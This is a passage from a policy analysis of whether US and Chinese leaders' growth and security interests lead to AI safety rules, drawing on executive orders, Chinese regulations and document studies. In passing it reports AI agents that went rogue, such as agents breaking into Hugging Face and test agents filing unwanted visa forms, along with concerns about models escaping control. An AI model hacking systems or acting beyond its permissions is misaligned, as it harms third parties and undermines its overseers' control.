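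Talks would still have two uses. American and Chinese experts could share warnings and methods for testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or escape human control. Better testing in either country would lower the risk of a disaster that crosses borders. Each side would also learn what the other was doing about safety. Sheehan thinks that without that knowledge, leaders will assume their rival is ignoring safety to win, and may feel pressure to do the same.

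Sharing safety methods is risky because learning to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. Sheehan would compare a method's gain in safety with its gain in capability. If it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Nobody can yet measure safety that precisely, so officials would often have to estimate. He suggests discussing testing in more general terms when technical exchanges look too dangerous.

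This does not require either government to believe the other's promises. After several detailed conversations, officials can usually tell whether their counterparts have thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards. Sheehan admits that this does not guarantee action. He also opposes trading Chinese safety measures for looser American export controls, because a government that accepted safety rules only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly. He would end the talks if Beijing wanted only such a trade.

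The Center for American Progress agrees that the talks do not need mutual trust. It thinks Washington has already shown that self-interest can overcome ideology, because an administration hostile to regulation set up an unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models. The Center calls this de facto licensing, although participation is formally voluntary.

Sheehan cautions that his proposal could prove insufficient if the technology develops in a dangerous direction. His approach works best when a safety rule is worthwhile for each country by itself, and a simple calculation shows how easily that condition can fail.

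### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They are not estimates of any real rule.

Suppose two countries of equal size are each considering a rule that requires developers to test frontier models before release. Costs and benefits below are percentages of one country's GDP.

- The rule costs *c* = 0.10 a year in staff, delays and lost sales.
- A severe incident at home would cost *D* = 8, roughly twice the fall in American output during the recession of 2007–09.
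- The rule cuts the yearly chance of such an incident by Δ*p* = 2 percentage points, which is worth 0.02 × 8 = 0.16 a year.
- If the rival adopts the same rule, fewer of its accidents spill across the border. This saves the home country a further *s* = 0.08.
- A country that adopts the rule while its rival does not also suffers a positional loss, *L*. This is what it loses relative to the rival, for example when customers or investors move to the faster country.

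The yearly gain, compared with having no rule in either country, is therefore:

adopting alone = Δ*p* × *D* − *c* − *L*

adopting together = Δ*p* × *D* − *c* + *s*

If the positional loss is 0.05, a country that adopts the rule alone gains 0.16 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.01, which is enough to make adoption worthwhile. If both countries adopt it, the positional loss disappears and each gains 0.16 − 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.14.

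If the positional loss is 0.10, a government that adopts the rule alone loses 0.04, so neither wants to go first, even though both would still gain 0.14 by adopting it together.

Now suppose leaders think the rule cuts the chance of an incident by only half a percentage point. Its benefit at home falls to 0.04, and the benefit from the rival's rule falls in proportion, to 0.02. Even joint adoption now looks like a loss, since 0.04 + 0.02 − 0.10 = −0.04.

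| What leaders believe | Both adopt | Home country adopts alone | Only the rival adopts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule cuts the chance by 2 points; positional loss 0.05 | +0.14 | +0.01 | +0.08 | Parallel governance |
| The rule cuts the chance by 2 points; positional loss 0.10 | +0.14 | −0.04 | +0.08 | Joint governance needed |
| The rule cuts the chance by 0.5 points; positional loss 0.05 | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.02 | No rule |

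*Yearly gain or loss to the home country in percent of GDP. Having no rule in either country counts as zero.*

In every case, both countries want growth and an accident would hurt them equally. Yet with these same interests, each government might adopt a rule on its own, both might need an agreement to adopt it, or neither might adopt it at all. Showing that both would suffer from a disaster is therefore not enough to predict what they will do.

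When the positional loss is 0.10, the kind of agreement the two governments need depends on whether the rival gains what the cautious country loses. The table assumes it gains nothing, perhaps because the lost customers buy less AI. In that case, a government whose rival adopts the rule gets 0.14 by adopting it too, instead of 0.08. Each government needs only to be confident that the other will adopt the rule, and the kind of talks Sheehan recommends could give them that confidence.

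But if customers and investors move to the rival, the rival gains the full 0.10. A government that lets the other side adopt the rule alone then gets 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.18, more than the 0.14 from cooperating, so each is tempted to promise the rule and then break the promise. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. To solve it, the two governments would need more than friendly conversation. They would need a way to check on each other and a penalty for cheating. Brundage and Werner suggest tracking the use of computing power, modeled on Cold War checks on nuclear tests.

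The result also depends heavily on how well the rule works. With a positional loss of 0.05, a country will adopt the rule alone only if it cuts the yearly chance of a severe incident by nearly 1.9 percentage points. Joint adoption is worthwhile if the cut is at least about 0.8 points. No one can say whether a real testing rule would achieve 0.5 points or 2, because there have been no severe incidents to count, so two intelligent advisers could read the same research and put their country in different rows of the table.

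Talks about evidence are therefore more valuable than they might seem. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says that a "huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what American researchers are observing. The Center for American Progress, which quotes her, wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face attack. If a briefing convinced Beijing that the risk was real and that testing would have helped, Beijing might move from the bottom row of the table towards the top. The briefing could have much less effect on China's own rules if it persuaded Chinese officials only that American labs were careless.

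Leaders can make the positional loss larger by believing in the race. GCSP quotes Trump as saying in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race is "probably going to win, period". To a president who believes this, falling slightly behind might be a far greater loss than 0.10 percent of GDP, and almost no safety rule would be worth adopting alone. Brundage and Werner's view of the market would make the loss smaller, because if customers prefer safe models, a country that adopts good rules might gain an advantage over its rival.

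### Whose losses, and how soon

The leaders who make a country's decisions may not share fully in its losses. Suppose a leader feels the whole cost of the rule, because companies complain and growth slows, but only part of the damage from an accident. With a positional loss of 0.05, adopting the rule alone would make sense to that leader only if they felt at least about 94 percent of the damage. For joint adoption, about 42 percent would be enough.

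Leaders who can blame someone else will feel less of the damage. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports Bessent as saying that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack and that AI labs "can slow down anytime they want to". Holding companies liable is reasonable and could make them more careful. But an incident costing 8 percent of American GDP would come to more than $2 trillion, which no AI lab could pay, so the public would bear most of the loss whoever was legally liable.

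If the Center for American Progress is right about the threat to the Party's rule, a disaster that cost China 8 percent of its GDP could also end that rule. Xi would then have a stronger reason to prevent it than the economic figures suggest. He would also have a strong reason to hide smaller accidents, which might embarrass the Party without endangering it. A leader who wants to avoid disaster may therefore still be secretive about accidents, even though other countries need early warning.

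The rule's value to a leader also depends on how long that leader expects to stay in office. Suppose the rule costs 0.10 a year from the beginning but prevents nothing for the first three years, because testers need time to learn what to look for. Apart from the positional loss and any benefit from the rival's rule, a leader with two years left would see a total cost of 0.20 and no benefit, while one who expected to stay for ten years would see a cost of 1.00 and a benefit of 1.12.

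Trump has to leave office in January 2029, while Xi has no term limit and so has more reason to think long term. This is one of the few advantages an autocracy has in governing AI. But long rule does not always make leaders patient, because a slump can make any government focus on the next year instead of the next decade. In Zhang's account, Beijing relaxed its regulation because it needed growth and investor confidence quickly.

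Term limits do not make every president short-sighted. Brundage and Werner point out that Trump said in his inaugural address that he wanted to be remembered as a peacemaker. A president who cares about his legacy has a reason to prevent a disaster after he leaves office, particularly if people could trace it back to him. But he might also expect to be remembered for winning the AI race, so the desire for a legacy does not reliably favour safety.

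These objections weaken the claim that self-interested leaders *will* adopt safety rules much more than they weaken Sheehan's claim that such leaders *can*. A selfish leader will probably regulate if they expect an accident soon, cannot escape the blame and do not fear falling behind. If any of these conditions is missing, the same leader may sensibly refuse.

### Similar dangers, different fears

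The argument's last step, from similar dangers to similar rules, is the weakest, partly because the two governments have yet to agree on which dangers matter most. In September Bessent said he wanted talks to settle this, and mentioned uncontrollable agents and attacks by non-state groups as possibilities.

Beijing had already raised a difficulty with any such list. In late August a post from China Central Television, the state broadcaster, said that talks should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress would start negotiations with that distinction. The demand is fair, but American officials often see the two as the same thing. Officials who regard a Chinese lead in AI as a security threat in itself see export controls as safety policy, whereas Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

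The governments also fear different things at home. Zhang found that Beijing regulated AI early mainly because it feared losing control over public discussion. No American administration has the same fear, but the current one has its own concerns about speech, and its AI Action Plan directs agencies to buy language models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". Each government could call its policy AI safety or AI trustworthiness, but neither policy would help stop a pathogen.

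Each country also sees the other as a danger. Brundage and Werner warn that if the United States seemed to want AI for military supremacy or for stirring up dissent in China, the Party might see American AI as a threat to its survival. It could then cut corners on safety to catch up, or do something worse. They want Washington to reassure Beijing that it has no such plan. That would be difficult, because Beijing knows that many Americans hope the Party will eventually lose power.

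Both governments want to lead the world in AI, and because only one can, this shared goal can lead to conflict. Brundage and Werner accept that the two countries share an interest in human survival but find that their interests diverge over relative gains and the distribution of power. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent similarly said that the two governments should work together on shared risks but that "our interests will not always coincide", as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

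The two governments could cooperate even though they fear different things. Castro argues that they can work together on technical safety and report incidents to each other without having the same laws. Greminger favours an agreement on what counts as an extreme risk and on minimum safeguards, which each government could carry out in its own way.

Agreement should be easiest on harms that neither government would want to cause. A criminal who used a chatbot to make a contagious disease would endanger both countries, so both have good reason to test models for that ability. Agreement on cyberattacks is much harder, because both governments fear them but also hack other countries. A model that is dangerous in a criminal's hands may be valuable to an intelligence agency. The two governments could easily agree that the public should not have such a model, while each still wanted one for itself.

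## Whether growth goals have produced security rules

According to the alignment argument, leaders who want growth and security will adopt safety rules out of self-interest. Both governments have been making AI policy for most of a decade, which is long enough to look for examples. A convincing example would be a rule binding on developers that leaders adopted because they feared a severe accident would harm their economy or security.

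Leaders rarely give their real reasons, so dates are often the best evidence. A rule that came out in May cannot be a response to an attack in July.

### China before ChatGPT

In a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan trace Chinese AI policy through four periods and find a cycle. The Party's leaders loosen the rules and look to AI for growth when they think China is behind in technology, then tighten control over companies and information when they feel strong. Economic conditions have usually reinforced this cycle, because leaders can more easily risk a crackdown during a boom.

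From 2017 to early 2020, China had very little AI regulation. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The science ministry ran the effort, and cities offered subsidies as they competed to become national hubs. Chinese start-ups received 11 percent of the world's equity funding for AI in 2016 and 48 percent in 2017, when American start-ups received 38 percent. The internet regulator, the CAC, had only a marginal role. The pursuit of growth explains this period well, and so does rivalry, since officials wanted to close the gap with the United States.

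A crackdown followed and lasted until late 2022. By then Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, so the Party believed the technology industry could withstand some punishment. Regulators stopped Ant Group's share listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The CAC also wrote China's first major AI rules, on recommendation algorithms (March 2022) and deepfakes (January 2023).

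Companies had to obey both. They registered their algorithms with the state and gave users a way to switch off personalised recommendations. Some provisions, such as a duty to "actively transmit positive energy", were too vague to enforce.

Both rules were meant to control information. A recommendation algorithm could replace the Party's chosen news with whatever each user liked, and a deepfake could put false words in an official's mouth. Neither rule had much to do with severe accidents, but they gave the CAC a registry and some experience of dealing with AI companies, which are also useful for safety regulation. The CAC used both when it came to regulate chatbots.

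### How the 2023 rules became softer

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it became obvious that Chinese developers had fallen behind. This came at a bad time for Beijing. China's economy grew only 3.1 percent that year, crowds were protesting against the zero-Covid lockdowns, and youth unemployment would reach 21.3 percent by June 2023. Washington had also restricted exports of advanced chips in October. Nobody knew yet that the early effect of those controls would be modest, since Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia would design new ones that complied.

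The CAC did not change course at first. In April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI that would have required developers to guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments. Technology companies lobbied quietly, particularly Baidu, which had just released a limited version of its chatbot. Singer and Sheehan call the pushback unprecedented.

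The final version, released in July, included many of the scholars' suggestions. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry responsible for growth, signed it second, after the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order indicates rank in the Chinese bureaucracy, so this was a promotion for the commission.

The title of legal scholar Zhang Linghan's analysis of the rules uses a common Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." This is almost the reverse of the alignment argument, which also starts from growth and security, because it presents slow growth as the danger.

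Lobbyists shaped the details of the softer text, and officials listened to them because of growth goals and rivalry. Angela Zhang thinks the relaxed approach may have given Chinese companies a short-term advantage, since American developers were fighting lawsuits over their training data.

This is the clearest Chinese case of growth goals weakening a rule, but the change probably did little harm to security. The impossible standard concerned the accuracy and diversity of content, and the remaining rules were still binding and burdensome. Regulators may also have decided that chatbots were less of a threat than social media, because a forbidden answer reaches one user while a forbidden post can reach millions. Whatever their reasoning, they became more comfortable with the technology. Companies filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 the year before.

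### The national AI law

During the crackdown, Chinese experts began discussing a single comprehensive AI law. Singer and Sheehan report that Beijing delayed it as part of the turn towards growth and adjusted its existing rules instead. The Party's July 2024 resolution on AI oversight did not lead to a statute either.

Academics have been less hesitant: ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a collection of expert comments from June 2026, describes complete drafts from three groups of legal scholars. The draft from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would make developers liable for inadequate safety testing and require them to set up whistleblower systems. A company that retaliated against an employee for raising a safety concern would face a penalty of at least 12 months' wages. Providers of AI agents would also have to let users withdraw an agent's permissions and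 shut it down.

None of these drafts is binding, and their prospects are uncertain. But scholars' drafts sometimes influence legislation in China. A professor at Renmin University led an expert draft of the personal data law in 2019 and took part in the whole legislative process. The statute that passed in 2021 was somewhat similar to that draft.

The delay may also reflect a preference for narrow rules. An August 2026 commentary in Caixin Global describes how China regulates each kind of AI separately, an approach that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University calls "agile governance". Officials can revise a narrow rule on deepfakes more easily than a general statute. The timing of the postponement still makes growth the best explanation, but the lack of a general law is weak evidence that Beijing has neglected safety.

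### After DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, restored Beijing's technological confidence, but the economy remained weak. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter was almost 50 percent lower than a year earlier. For the first time since 2017, technological confidence and economic growth were moving in opposite directions. The old cycle no longer gave a clear prediction, because Beijing had tended towards control when it was confident in its technology and towards leniency when the economy was weak.

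In March 2025 Chinese regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, and the Cyberspace Administration of China planned a digital identity scheme that would give the state more user data. Provincial authorities reportedly screened DeepSeek's potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its staff, and some employees reportedly gave up their passports. Rivalry with the United States explains these restrictions, which protect DeepSeek's secrets but don't make its models safer.

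At the same time, state-owned companies and local governments were hurrying to adopt DeepSeek's models, and the State Council issued its AI Plus targets that August. Some Chinese scholars argued that this "addition" of AI throughout the economy also needed a "subtraction" of unsafe practices.

The best Chinese evidence for the alignment argument is the instructions on AI agents that three agencies gave developers in May 2026, and the compulsory standard that officials have begun drafting. The government wants agents and smart devices almost everywhere by 2030, which gives it a clear economic reason to make them reliable. The agencies acted two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so they were not reacting to that attack.

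Anthropic's Mythos made AI safety look more urgent, but it also gave Beijing a reason to compete harder. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Chinese officials asked for access and did not get it. One contributor to ChinaFile writes that China reacted with both worry about its own cyber defences and a new urgency to build comparable weapons. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the security company 360, said the winners would be those who used agents and computing power to build the next generation of offensive and defensive systems.

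Beijing released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework that September. Both earlier versions had also come out in September, so the attack doesn't explain the timing, though it may have influenced the contents.

China does not always put growth first. A court in Hangzhou recently ruled that a company had illegally dismissed a quality-control supervisor who refused a lower-paid job after AI took over much of his work. Such rulings make AI more expensive to adopt, but courts probably issue them because mass unemployment would threaten social stability. Beijing will accept economic costs to avoid a danger it sees as concrete, and it has only recently begun to see rogue AI agents that way.

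### Washington's deregulation in 2025

The first of eight guiding principles in Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 was that AI must be "safe and secure". The text on GovInfo says this requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. The order imposed testing and reporting duties on developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. It rested mainly on expert forecasts of harm, because no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. Donald Trump revoked it about 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

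He was open about his reasons. At the launch of the AI Action Plan in July, he promised to do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported. The same plan warned of cyberattacks and biological weapons, so officials knew about the dangers, but they gave priority to growth and the race with China.

The administration also opposed state AI laws. Its Justice Department joined a lawsuit in which Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law does not address severe harms, so opposing it does not prove opposition to security rules. The legislative framework that the White House sent to Congress in March 2026 would create no new regulator and would override state AI laws, according to a summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). By early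 2026 the federal government had removed the main duties it had placed on frontier developers and was trying to remove those imposed by states.

### Mythos and the June order

Mythos led at least part of the administration to change its mind. The legal site Mondaq names it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as catalysts for what followed. Both models could find and exploit severe software flaws on their own and at scale. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testers review their models before release, according to TechYes' *Trump ai executive order* (2026). Some officials publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new medicines.

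Trump was due to sign an executive order in front of technology executives on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled the event after an overnight lobbying campaign by Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also reports that Sacks and other industry leaders had called the president.

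In public Trump gave a different reason. He said the United States was ahead of China and everyone else, and that he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (PBS, *Trump signs executive order*). This plainly expresses the fear of positional loss. But it doesn't prove that the fear was the real cause, since the executives who lobbied him would presumably have used the same argument.

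He signed a revised version on 2 June without a ceremony. The biggest change cut the government's time to examine a model from 90 days to 30. Like the final order, the May draft banned compulsory licensing, so the lobbyists weakened an order that was already voluntary.

The White House text contains these main measures:

| What Trump ordered | Deadline | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger cyber defences for military and civilian government systems | 30 days | Federal agencies |
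| A clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and distribute fixes | 30 days | Agencies; companies can choose to join |
| A classified test of models' hacking ability | 60 days | Agencies |
| A framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models | 60 days | Agencies must write it, but developers need not use it |
| Priority for prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None | Federal prosecutors |

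The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends on hacking ability alone. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at finding software flaws would not qualify.

Under the text, the review period of up to 30 days comes before the developer gives a model to "other trusted partners". News reports usually describe it as coming before the model's public release, which could be much later. The government may therefore see a model earlier than the reports suggest, and a developer could use the partners' trial period to fix whatever the testers find.

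Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, saw a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use the arrangement to gain influence over content. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, takes a position between them. It calls the framework voluntary in form but finds that it builds significant institutions, and describes it as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release.

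The White House seemed uneasy about its executive order on AI. It said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, because oversight would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Officials finished the access framework by the 1 August deadline but had not published it when they briefed companies three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the briefing.

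PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the new review to the compulsory one that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. He brought back part of it for security reasons, but made it weaker because of lobbying and rivalry. The episode is still fairly good evidence for the alignment argument, because an administration that disliked regulation acted within about two months of learning what Anthropic's Mythos model could do, without waiting for a disaster. But it learned about Mythos because Anthropic chose to announce it, and there might have been no order if the developer had been less candid.

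### From Hugging Face to the Accord

The June order could hardly have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were still being tested internally and a review shortly before release would have come too late. The break-in did not lead to a quick federal rule. The access framework of 1 August responded to the June order, and Trump had set the framework's deadline before the break-in.

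The states acted first. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) finds that worry about recent breaches by AI agents helped prompt a wave of state laws, which include duties to report serious incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. These laws bind developers, so the clearest legal effect of the summer's incidents came from the states, even though Washington was trying to stop them.

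In Washington the incidents worked mostly through the companies. Many of the executives who met Trump on 29 September had called for a slowdown after agents went rogue, according to an earlier edition of the Associated Press story on the meeting that three of the agency's reporters later expanded. At the meeting Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord, a single page with four commitments:

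- The companies will monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure that they do not hack into systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently.
- An independent committee of each company's board will oversee the process.

Unlike the June order, the Accord covers biological and chemical dangers as well as cyber ones, and it deals with what models do inside the company. Its wording on models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" describes almost exactly what went wrong in July. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* prints most of the Accord's text.

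The pledge has no legal force. *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes Musk praising it as companies "grading each other's homework", after previously grading only their own. Signers accept that it may "make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time. Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in 2023, when models were much weaker. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting, but his company is not among the six signers.

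Trump praised the executives for a technology that he said would bring "unbelievable growth". That goal contributed to the Accord because growth depends on data centres, and voters of both parties were objecting to data centres near their homes. A public that trusted AI companies would presumably accept more construction. With the midterm elections weeks away, the executives also agreed to help local schools or reduce energy costs.

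This is the closest the US has come to making a safety commitment for the sake of growth. It also shows the weakness of that motive, because a leader who mainly wants to calm voters gets much of the benefit from the announcement, whether or not anyone carries it out. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" because, he said, the consequences of hacking incidents will only grow as models get better.

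### Clayton's task force

On 4 October, Trump picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027.

The task force's members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Sacks participates from outside. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter covers biosecurity, the water supply and standards for advanced models, but also the possible effects of excessive regulation. The task force will consider whether the law should require AI labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards.

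Clayton explained why on 17 October, saying that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that he cited a case in which Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during testing. He gave this as an example of why the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of products that hack websites.

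Few officials in either country have tied a possible rule to a particular incident as openly as Clayton. The incident was very minor, but it involved a government website, which may have made it harder to dismiss than expert warnings. Clayton also said that the government should not hold developers back, so he prefers a rule that would burden them little. For now he can only make recommendations, and Representative Lori Trahan objected that the initiative lacks authority from Congress.

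On 3 December the task force met the signers of the Accord and agreed on deadlines. The companies are to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of 2026, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance, also by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make broken commitments easier to notice but do not add a penalty for them.

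### What moved policy

The table sets out the main steps. The explanations are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Date | Step | Best explanation | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 – January 2023 | Chinese rules on algorithms and deepfakes | Control of information | Companies |
| July 2023 | China softens its generative AI rules | Growth, with help from lobbying | Companies, mostly on content |
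| From 2023 | China postpones its national AI law | Growth | Nobody |
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | Growth and rivalry | Nobody; it ended duties on developers |
| March 2025 | Chinese labelling rules | Control of information | Companies |
| May 2026 | Chinese measures on AI agents | Growth and security | Developers, once the compulsory standard is final |
| June 2026 | Trump's executive order | Security, after Mythos | Federal agencies |
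| September 2026 | White House Accord | Incidents and public opposition | Nobody |
| October 2026 | Clayton's task force | Incidents | Nobody so far |

Growth goals have delayed or weakened rules more often than they have produced them. They softened China's 2023 draft and postponed its national law, and together with rivalry they ended the duties in Biden's order. The Chinese work on agents is the only plausible case of growth goals producing a binding security rule, and its compulsory part is unfinished. The argument that the leaders' interests align is stronger on security. Both governments took the danger of AI hacking seriously as soon as a model could clearly do it, and neither needed the other's agreement to do so.

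Forecasts alone achieved much less. Scientists had warned about losing control of AI for years before leaders in either country treated it as urgent. Biden acted on the forecasts, but his successor undid that work in a day. Mythos and the rogue agents of summer 2026 then persuaded people who had ignored or mocked the warnings.

But the forecasts were somewhat useful. In 2024, when the case for testing rested largely on predictions, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models with government testers. The agreements outlasted Biden's order, so the US government already had testers with some experience when Mythos appeared. American officials could build on that earlier work, much as the CAC had reused its algorithm registry for chatbots.

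Habit is a rival explanation for the whole sequence. A contributor to ChinaFile observes that both countries are regulating AI the way they regulated the internet. China wrote many detailed rules, focused on information, while the United States left most things to companies and the courts. If that is right, growth and security affected when each government acted, but each would have used its usual methods whatever its leaders wanted.

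### Why the causes are hard to separate

A comparison of two countries over a few years cannot isolate a cause. In China, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together until 2025, so the earlier periods cannot show which mattered more, and too little time has passed since then to settle it.

Any of several developments could also have changed the US draft order. Between April and June 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, Trump visited Beijing and agreed to talks about AI, and industry leaders lobbied against the draft. Sacks, who had favoured a hands-off policy, was no longer AI czar. The two countries aren't independent cases either, because Mythos alarmed both governments at once and each watches what the other does.

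Published rules are also an incomplete sample, because officials may have abandoned strict proposals before outsiders heard of them. If Trump had cancelled the 90-day review a few weeks earlier, outsiders probably wouldn't have heard of it. Such proposals are even harder to see in Beijing. It is therefore difficult to know how often growth goals block a rule, and estimates are likely to be too low.

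Most importantly, neither country has had an AI disaster that noticeably damaged its economy. The alignment argument is about leaders who fear that kind of loss, but so far they have reacted only to a frightening model, a break-in and incomplete visa forms. Weak rules after these small incidents do not prove that leaders would adopt weak rules after a large one, but they give little reason to expect strong rules beforehand, when they would be most useful.

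## Whether the two countries' rules for frontier models are converging

According to the last step of the alignment argument, similar dangers will lead the two governments to adopt similar rules. Chinese developers must follow more AI rules than American developers do, so Trump was wrong to tell CBS News in November that "China has no guardrails" apart from whatever Xi decides (Khaleej Times, *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety as rogue bots and Nvidia scandal*, 2026). It is harder to say how many of China's rules deal with the dangers that worry Americans.

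Rules can converge in three ways. Two governments may name the same risks, such as an engineered pathogen. They may use the same instruments, such as testing before release. Or they may enforce the same duties, so that a developer who skips the test is penalized in either country. Naming a risk requires almost nothing of a government, so agreement on risks is weak evidence that agreement on duties will follow.

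### What researchers found in the documents

The most detailed comparison comes from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most of them from 2023 or later. They took the government texts from a database of digital policy and a Concordia AI report, and added white papers and model papers from companies. They covered only national policy, which excluded California's, but made an exception for two Chinese draft laws written by scholars.

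People fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of the researchers then separately graded the overlap on each topic and settled disagreements by discussion. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" meant partial agreement with important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings. The scale had no grade for topics that one country ignored.

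| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and officials together |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; lack of robustness; decisions nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
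| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; controls on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

Severe harms come under "dangerous capabilities" in the middle row. Siddiqui and colleagues found fairly strong overlap there on chemical and biological weapons, some on cyberattacks and little on persuasion. A few Chinese documents mentioned models that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents discussed these much more.

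The bottom row looks more important now than in 2024. The researchers found little common ground on risk assessment or disclosure, and California and New York have since built their frontier laws around risk assessments and published safety plans.

An older study, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024), gives a more hopeful picture. Wasil and Durgin collected public statements by scientists, company leaders and officials. They found people in both countries who worried about AI escaping human control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster. For example, computer scientists at Peking University had written that such an explosion would be catastrophic by default. But Wasil and Durgin searched for terms such as "existential risk", kept only statements that acknowledged extreme dangers, and say their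 search was neither systematic nor comprehensive. Their study is good evidence that influential Chinese experts had these worries by 2024, but it cannot show how common the worries were.

US and Chinese national AI policies were moving apart, but local ones looked alike, according to a study summarised by the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) in Singapore. A scholar there and three co-authors analysed 200 policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, by close reading and by tracking which terms appeared together. They compared four leading AI regions (California, Virginia, Beijing and Guangdong) with four less developed ones (Montana, South Dakota, Qinghai and Ningxia). They found that a region's wealth and technical capacity mattered more than its political system. California and Guangdong, for example, both try to attract talent and connect companies with universities.

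That finding concerns industrial policy and has little bearing on whether anyone in Guangdong tests models for their ability to help make a pathogen. The documents also predate California's frontier law.

### Why matching documents can mislead

Chinese and American officials can use the same word for quite different tests. In 2024 the state think tank CAICT tested Chinese models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. It later renamed the category. American officials were concerned about chemical weapons, and Biden's executive order dealt with how much more a model would help someone build a weapon than the internet already does. A chatbot that refuses a forbidden question passes the Chinese test, but it could still fail the American one by coaching an amateur through a series of innocent-looking questions.

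"Registration" also meant different things in the two countries. Biden's order required notices about models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs), because more training usually makes a model more capable. China's registry covers services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, whatever their size. Siddiqui and colleagues graded the overlap as moderate, which is fair as a comparison of policy tools but reveals little about what officials wanted to know.

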